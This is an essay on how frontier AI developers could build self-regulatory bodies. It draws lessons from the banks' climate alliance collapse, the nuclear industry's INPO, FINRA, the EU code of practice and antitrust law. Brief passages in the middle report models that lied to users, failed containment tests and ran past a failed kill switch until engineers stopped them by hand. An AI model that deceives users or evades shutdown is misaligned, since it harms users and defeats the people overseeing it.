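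Members were still tightening the standard in March 2024, nine months before the large banks began to leave. UNEP FI (2024), the UN finance initiative that convened the alliance, announced that members had voted to extend their climate targets to capital markets, where banks help clients issue shares and bonds. The change needed two-thirds of the votes cast and a turnout of more than half the members, and Sustainable Investor reported that it comfortably met both conditions.

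| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves |
| 20 December 2024 | Wells Fargo announces its exit |
| 31 December 2024 | Citigroup and Bank of America announce theirs |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley leaves |
| By 9 January 2025 | JPMorgan Chase leaves, the last of the six largest US banks |
| January 2025 | Five large Canadian banks leave |
| Early 2025 | Five of the six Japanese members and Australia's Macquarie leave |
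| April 2025 | Remaining members loosen the standard; Triodos leaves in protest |
| Summer 2025 | HSBC leaves, followed by Barclays and UBS |
| 27 August 2025 | The alliance pauses its work and starts a vote on ending membership |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance ceases operations |

ClimaTalk's *Dropouts* is the main source for the departures up to early 2025. Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025) adds that JPMorgan gave no reason for leaving.

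American politicians had been pressing the banks for years. e-mc2.gr's *The world's biggest climate finance coalition is in crisis* reports that the attorneys general of 19 Republican-led states began an investigation in 2022. Some lawmakers alleged that membership in the alliance broke antitrust law, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Rives (2024) reported that when Wells Fargo left, the attorney general of Texas credited the state's own investigation.

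The April vote replaced the aim of limiting global warming to 1.5°C with one of keeping it "well below" 2°C while "striving for" 1.5°C. GTR's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* found that some requirements had become recommendations. Banks previously had to set targets within 18 months of joining, and either follow the guidelines or explain why they hadn't. ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank, noted that the new version dropped both duties. The alliance's press release, reprinted in Ethical Marketing News' *Net-Zero Banking Alliance renews mandate with increased focus on unlocking opportunities*, described the vote as backing for plans to strengthen its support for members.

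Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in ethical lending, left the alliance because of the weaker terms, BusinessGreen reported in *Net Zero Banking Alliance votes 'overwhelmingly' to loosen requirements*. Hirschman expected this kind of exit from members who care most about quality. The alliance had already lost other members while its rules were strict.

More than 120 banks remained at the time of the April vote, so the alliance had lost at most about a sixth of its members. But Sustainability Online's *Withdrawal of banks from climate alliances risks eroding public trust* put the loss at 39% of members' total assets. When the remaining members voted to close the alliance, they kept its guidance. UNEP FI (2025) had presented the plan as a move from a membership body to a "framework initiative". The guidance is still public, but banks no longer have an obligation to one another to follow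 it. UNEP FI credits the guidance and related materials with helping almost 150 banks set more than 500 industry-specific targets.

### Why the banks left

Pressure from the United States best explains the order of departures. The six American banks left within about five weeks of each other, soon after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. ESG Dive (2025) describes an exodus that began in the United States, spread to Canada, and then reached other countries. The 2022 investigation had not caused a rush to leave, so the prospect of a hostile federal government probably made the older threats more serious.

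The pressure also reached banks elsewhere. Although the European Union had written net zero into law, some of its banks were considering leaving, partly because they feared Americans would accuse them of bias against oil (Insurance Journal, 2025). Southeast Asian members reaffirmed their climate efforts even after the alliance closed, according to Eco-Business' *As NZBA shuts down membership model, Southeast Asian banks reaffirm decarbonisation efforts*. Perhaps they had less to fear from American politicians, though a bank can keep its targets and still be glad to lose the membership.

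Imitation may have sped up the collapse. Each departure left the remaining banks in a smaller, less influential group and made them more conspicuous to its critics. Hartanto et al. studied the share prices of 102 listed banks between December 2024 and August 2025. On average, leaving had no significant effect on a bank's own shares, but the remaining banks' shares fell on several exit dates. Hartanto et al. conclude that investors came to see continued membership as costly once the alliance began to lose credibility.

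Share prices may have fallen because investors took each exit as news about political pressure on all members, so the fall does not prove that banks copied one another. Separating imitation from political pressure would require knowing whether Morgan Stanley would have left if Goldman Sachs had stayed. BankTrack's *The NZBA's moment of truth* notes that Royal Bank of Canada stayed when Canada's five other large members left in January, so neither political pressure nor the example of other banks made every bank leave at once.

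The third possibility is that the terms no longer suited the banks. High energy prices had made fossil fuels more profitable, and Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* argues that banks that cut lending to oil and gas companies lost business to competitors. In *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat*, Triodos's chief economist, Stegeman (2025), also blames the retreat on the defence of short-term profits.

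However, the commitments do not seem to have changed lending much. In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Marques-Ibanez and Verner (2024) found that banks with commitments in 19 European countries changed their lending and interest rates no differently from other banks. The banks most exposed to polluting industries were also more likely to make a commitment, much as dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care. The study does not cover American banks' lending at home, but it suggests that members could satisfy the terms without giving up much business.

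The timing also suggests that the terms were not the main cause. If strict rules had driven the banks out, the April vote to loosen them should have slowed the departures, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left after it. Loosening the targets could not address the complaint that the banks were wrong to coordinate at all. Most likely, political pressure started the departures and earlier exits made later ones easier, while the terms mattered most to Triodos.

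The bargaining theory fits the banks less well than it fits states. None of the large banks that left in the first wave gave an official reason, so the alliance could not tell which concession might have kept them. Leaving also had no significant effect on banks' share prices, according to Yildirim and Vanwalleghem's *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, although founding members' shares had fallen by an average of 2% when they joined. A state that leaves an organisation damages its reputation, whereas these banks may have reduced their legal risk by leaving.

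A sister group of asset managers survived in a weaker form. It suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. In October it dropped the requirement that members commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). A body like this would still count as alive under the 2024 study's definition.

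### If one of six developers left

The Frontier Model Forum would lose a sixth of its members if one left. The banking alliance had lost about the same share by April 2025, after more than a dozen departures. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would lose a third of its members if one of its three founders left before anyone else joined.

The research on states offers little guidance for such small groups. In the 2024 study, most withdrawals involved less than 10% of an organisation's members, and losses above 30% were rare. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also left out two very small organisations in which a withdrawal practically meant the end of the organisation. A three-member organisation ends by definition when it loses one member. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, found that organisations are most likely to end if they are new, have few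 members or lack a central structure. The planned Authority would meet at least the first two conditions.

In a body this small, the same company is often both a founder and a powerful member. All three companies behind the Authority are founders, as are four of the Forum's six members. The 2024 study links a founder's exit to the body's death and a powerful member's exit to its survival, so its results point in opposite directions if Google or OpenAI leaves. The reasons behind these results may be more useful than the results themselves. A body can survive a powerful member's exit if the remaining members can still achieve its purpose. The bauxite producers could not achieve theirs without Australia, which supplied too much of the market.

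When a standard delays dangerous models, the effect of a departure depends on how close the leaver is to the frontier. If a developer several months behind the leaders left, the others could go on testing with little immediate loss. If the leading developer left and sped up, the others' restraint would do much less to reduce the danger, and they would lose customers. A coalition that was barely large enough to be worthwhile, like the group of three in the earlier six-firm calculation, would then abandon the standard.

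The order in which members leave can also affect how many others follow. Suppose developer A stays only if all five others do, B needs four others, C three, D two and E one, while F would stay even if alone. If A leaves for some outside reason, each of the remaining five still has four partners, so nobody follows. If C leaves first, A and then B follow, and three members remain. If F leaves first, everyone else eventually leaves too. These thresholds are invented, but they show why losing the most committed member could do far more damage than losing the most reluctant one.

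Shared pressure could be even more dangerous, because it can make members leave without one of them going first. The banking alliance had members in 44 countries, and some of those furthest from American politics kept their climate plans. The Forum has only American members, so an antitrust complaint like the one lawmakers made against the banks could drive them all out together.

Losing a member's money would probably be a smaller problem for the Forum than losing that member's reports of security flaws and access to unreleased models, which the others could not replace. If the six members paid equal shares of the Forum's $3 million in revenue, one departure would cost it $500,000, which the other five could easily cover.

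A notice period would give the other members time to respond. Most international organisations require six months to a year, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend using that time to negotiate instead of treating the departure as final. A developer could still release a dangerous model during six months' notice unless it remained bound by the testing rules until the notice ended. Requiring the departing developer to state its reasons would also help members judge whether changing the test might keep it or whether, as with the banks, it objected to membership itself.

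## What makes cheating and leaving costly

A notice period does little to deter a developer that has decided to leave. If a body punishes cheating without putting non-members at a disadvantage, it may drive members away. Suppose a developer gains 3 in reputation from membership, loses 5 by complying, and is always caught if it cheats. If non-members face no disadvantage, complying leaves the developer 2 worse off than leaving.

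| Rules | Join and comply | Join and cheat | Stay out | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | −2 | 3 | 0 | Joins and cheats |
| Penalty of 6 for cheating | −2 | −3 | 0 | Stays out |
| The same penalty, and staying out costs 4 | −2 | −3 | −4 | Joins and complies |

The developer also benefits from the other members' precautions, but it gets that benefit whatever it does, so the table leaves it out. Private bodies can seldom put outsiders at a disadvantage by themselves and usually need an insurer or the law to do it.

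### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American utilities recognised that one company's mistakes could affect them all. They responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects nuclear plants. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company legally responsible for running or building a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since.

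About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people, some from other utilities, examines each plant. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies and review maintenance, training and radiation protection. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). The utility's chief executive receives the rating privately, but Oil & Gas Journal reports that all plants also receive grades at a conference of utility chief executives, so a bad grade is embarrassing even though the public never sees it.

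If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO can raise it with the chief executive, then with the board, and finally suspend the company's membership. As of 2007, it had never suspended a member. Suspension would make it harder for the utility to get insurance, and there are few other insurers to turn to. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that a single mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities.

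The insurer's members have authorised it to read INPO's inspection reports, and they have good reason to, because they pay for one another's accidents. According to the rating agency AM Best, the insurer can charge each member an extra ten times its annual premium, so a utility that pays $5 million a year could owe another $50 million after an accident at another utility's plant. Ellis, who headed INPO, lists insurance rates among the ways to hold utilities to account, so a poor rating may cost a utility money long before it is suspended.

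American nuclear plants have improved greatly since INPO began. In the early 1980s the typical plant produced 63% of its potential output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. But these are INPO's own figures, and because every operator belonged, there are no non-members to compare them with, as there were in the studies of Responsible Care. Other pressures could also explain the improvement, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator, was inspecting the same plants, and utilities earn more from a reactor that runs reliably.

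The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that the regulator mattered a great deal. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described that history in a letter, which Austin (1988) forwarded to the NRC on behalf of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant its lowest rating, and managers respond defensively |
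| October 1986 | INPO raises the rating to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders a shutdown after reports of operators sleeping on duty |
| September 1987 | INPO again gives the plant its lowest rating |

INPO had detected the decline 27 months before the shutdown, but its warnings did not fix the problem. Neither did the NRC's, although its chairman had met Philadelphia Electric's chief executive in November 1986. After the shutdown, the company hired 29 people from outside for a new nuclear organisation and began looking for an outsider to lead it. Pate's letter gives INPO's side of the story, but Austin accepted that the company's earlier response had been inadequate.

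An AI version of INPO would need far more money than the Frontier Model Forum has. INPO had 27 members and a budget of $81.6 million in 2007, or about $3 million per member, compared with about $500,000 per member for the Forum. NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* puts INPO's current budget at about $110 million and its staff at about 375, including employees on loan from the industry.

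Developers would also be more reluctant than utilities to let their rivals in. Utilities compete only in some areas, whereas an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic could learn secrets that OpenAI would like to use. INPO's system for accrediting training suggests a partial solution. An independent board decides whether to accredit each plant's training programmes, and utilities can hold at most two of its five seats.

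The regulator is harder to copy. INPO keeps its ratings private, but if it finds a defect that federal rules require a utility to report, it must ensure that the NRC learns of it. AI developers in the United States have no equivalent of the NRC. According to TechCentral, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 showed that Washington could disable a leading model overnight, but occasional emergency orders are no substitute for regular inspections. Even the nuclear arrangement may be less secure than it was. At a February 2026 roundtable held by the Center on Global Energy Policy, participants discussed recent challenges to the NRC's independence.

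### Compulsory membership: FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body, can fine, suspend or expel a brokerage. A voluntary body could adopt the same penalties, but a developer could escape them by resigning. A brokerage that resigned from FINRA would have to give up its business, because US securities law requires nearly every firm that trades for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one.

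Because FINRA has so much power over its members, the government supervises it closely. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision. The court was concerned that a private body might make the final decision on whether a company stayed in business.

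A private AI body whose approval was required for release would face the same objection. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas examines whether such a body would be constitutional. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he thinks existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of advanced models. That is an argument for using private experts, but a government that lacks expertise will struggle to review their decisions.

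Compulsory membership stops firms from leaving, but it doesn't ensure that anyone catches those that cheat. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades while he ran an enormous fraud through an advisory business that FINRA did not supervise. An AI body would have a similar gap if it tested every model before release but had no authority over models that developers used only internally. Steele (2026) concludes from the experience of finance, in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

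No law forces developers to join the planned Standards Authority, so it would lack the power that makes brokers obey FINRA.

### A legal advantage for signatories: the EU code

The European Union rewards developers for signing a voluntary code. Its AI Act sets duties, in fairly broad terms, for every company that offers general-purpose models in the EU. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. A developer that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it is obeying the law. One that does not sign has to show this another way and can expect more questions from the Commission.

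A signatory that left would lose this easier route but would still have to obey the Act. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of $164.5 billion in 2024, 3% would be about $4.9 billion, compared with California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

Even so, Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, so the legal advantage was evidently enough for most leading developers. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which suggests that it objected more to the rules on copyright and transparency than to those on safety.

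Under the Act, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, the Commission has had this power for only four months, so it is too soon to tell whether signatories will fare better than Meta. The Commission is also trying persuasion. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised in September to invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down.

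### What outsiders can detect

A penalty deters cheating only if members think they are likely enough to be caught. In the opening example, cheating saves a member 5, so a penalty of 6 works only if the chance of detection is above 83%. With a penalty of 20, the chance would only have to be above 25%.

Developers can raise the chance of catching cheating by testing each other's models. When OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025, each reached the other's models through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

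According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic have since been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models through an API, with a guarantee that neither will keep the other's data. A contract would make it harder for either to withdraw access after an embarrassing result. But commercial models are already on sale, so these tests would come too late to stop a dangerous release. The proposed terms would not have given Anthropic access to GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, which OpenAI cancelled on 28 September 2026 after its own tests found that the model was adept at lying to users.

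Elon Musk has suggested that developers test one another's models before release. That would help with a case like GPT-6.1 Astra, but each developer would also see its rivals' products early and have a commercial reason to find fault with them. Government testers do not have that conflict of interest, but developers can decline voluntary testing. Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, the first time this had happened with a major model.

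In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access, which could let them notice problems that never reach customers. That month, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that their containment measures had failed in tests. In another September incident, an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

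| Who tests | What they can see | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| A rival with API access | How a released model responds | Unreleased models, training and internal test results |
| A rival testing before release | A finished model before customers get it | Models that the developer uses only internally |
| A government office, if testing is voluntary | Models that the developer submits | Models that it does not submit |
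| An evaluator working inside the developer | Training runs, internal models and incident records, if the contract allows | Whatever the developer withholds |

Embedded evaluators see the most, but they may become too friendly with the company, especially if it pays them. They may also have trouble getting documents. Philadelphia Electric refused INPO's first request to see its investigation into the sleeping operators, and agreed only after Pate telephoned and insisted. An AI evaluator's contract should therefore specify which records it can read and whom it may tell if the developer refuses access.

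### Which agreements antitrust law threatens

In the United States, competitors that agree on a safety rule and punish violators may violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds automatically, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output.

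*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court might see a joint pause as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until it is safe to continue. The legal risk depends on who decides to pause. If each developer decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. The risk grows if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor and the auditor triggers the pauses, since one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. A formal pact between the developers carries the most risk.

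The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause hold are also evidence of an agreement between the companies, and good intentions may not protect them under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competition on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders, but a company could spend years in court before the question was settled.

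| Agreement between competing developers | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Share security flaws and jailbreaks | Low |
| Write a common test that each may use as it chooses | Fairly low, if the process is fair |
| Let a common auditor decide when each must pause | Substantial |
| Agree on release dates or a joint pause | High |
| Refuse to deal with a company that rejects the standard | High, especially without a fair hearing |

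Simcoe (2013) explains in *Governing the Anti-commons* that a 2004 US law gives standards bodies some protection in antitrust cases. Courts judge their activities by the rule of reason, and registered bodies do not have to pay the triple damages that plaintiffs can normally claim. The law does not protect the companies that take part in a standards body, and the body can be liable for what those companies' employees do. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers because a committee chairman had acted in the interests of his employer.

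A boycott would be especially risky legally, for example if the members of a safety body agreed not to sell computing power to a developer that refused its tests. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, which had made its members cut their wire connections to a Dallas securities dealer without giving the dealer a hearing. INPO's approach looks safer, because the insurer reads the reports and makes its own decision.

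### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one, since OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Some antitrust experts agreed that existing law allows companies to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe, citing an earlier statement by the antitrust authorities that companies may share information on cybersecurity. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

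OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than it seems. Lehane was defending talks about safety, while Amodei also wanted developers to coordinate on how fast they improve their models. Lehane could be right about the talks even if an agreement to slow down would be illegal.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that on 15 September he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The concern was that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies cooperate. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption that companies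 sought from Congress and regulators as "broad", but Amodei's essay had not requested a broad exemption.

A month earlier, Ferguson had called competition between developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as evidence, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An agreement to slow down might well make releases less frequent, so the FTC could see the agreement's success as a loss of competition.

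On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer that the other companies accepted, and the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

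Even if the consumers lose, the case gives company lawyers a reason to advise against clear public commitments, which rivals need to trust one another. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter joint testing and information sharing even when clearly beneficial. The Department of Justice and the FTC could reduce that fear with new guidance, and by June 2026 they had opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors.

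### Ostrom's conditions for self-government

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had long managed themselves. She identified eight conditions that those that lasted tended to meet, and Simcoe adapted them to standards bodies. The table applies these conditions to INPO and the main AI bodies.

| Condition | INPO | AI bodies in December 2026 |
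|---|---|---|
| The rules suit local circumstances | Weaker plants get closer monitoring | Partly; the White House accord lets each company set its own controls |
| Those affected can help change the rules | Utilities elect the board and help write the criteria | Members can, but the public and most small developers cannot |
| The government accepts the body's right to make rules | Yes; the NRC has a formal agreement with it | Doubtful for any agreement on pace |
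| Several levels of organisation work together | Plants, utilities, INPO and a world association | Partly; several bodies exist, with few links between them |
| Boundaries are clear | All US operators belong | Clear for the Forum, unsettled for the Standards Authority |
| Monitors answer to the members | INPO's board, which the members elect, oversees inspections | Weak; each company in the accord hires its own auditor |
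| Penalties start small and grow | Yes, up to suspension | None announced |
| Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Talks between chief executives, then with the utility's board | No announced procedure |

The AI bodies come closer to meeting the conditions on organisation than those on enforcement. The lack of small penalties is probably the easiest gap to fill. Ostrom contrasted penalties that increase gradually with the threat, in repeated games like those described earlier, to end all cooperation after one act of cheating. Members may doubt that the others would carry out that threat, but they can easily believe that a body will send a warning letter.

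Simcoe found few examples of gradual penalties in standards bodies, perhaps because excluding users makes a shared technology less valuable. Safety bodies have a different reason to avoid exclusion. An expelled developer can go on releasing models, whereas a fisherman who loses access to a fishery stops depleting it. Most of the pressure therefore has to come before expulsion. A body could begin with a private warning, then inform the other members, and then publish the failure. These steps do not stop anyone from selling a product, so they would probably carry less antitrust risk than a boycott.

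### Deterring members and protecting incumbents

Stronger enforcement may discourage developers from joining, as in the second row of the opening table. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code fits this pattern. The best answer is to bind companies even if they stay out. A utility outside INPO would still be regulated by the NRC and need insurance, and Meta still has to obey the AI Act.

Developers' existing incentives to move at a safe pace are evidently not enough to prevent every serious mistake, since four companies, including Meta, confirmed containment failures in September. Mark Zuckerberg has argued that these incentives are already strong without coordinated intervention, which, if true, would make penalties unnecessary.

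Putting companies that stay out of a body at a disadvantage also strengthens the critics' charge that leading companies could use its rules against newcomers. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, and that the effect of regulation depends on its content. In June he had proposed mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A start-up whose models were far too weak to pose these risks could reasonably be exempt. But newcomers have no reason to rely on Anthropic's good intentions, so the rules themselves would need to protect them.

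INPO and FINRA already use some protections of this kind. INPO bases its dues on a member's number of plant sites and reactors, so small utilities pay less. FINRA needs the SEC's approval to change its rules. An AI body could charge fees in proportion to revenue and let an independent panel decide disputed cases.

Ferguson objected to companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. If Congress required every developer above a certain capability to stop when a model failed a test, the companies would hardly need an exemption, since Felstead points out that obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. In June Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent. Large developers would certainly lobby over its terms, but so could Cohere, Meta and the public, who cannot lobby inside a body that has not admitted them.
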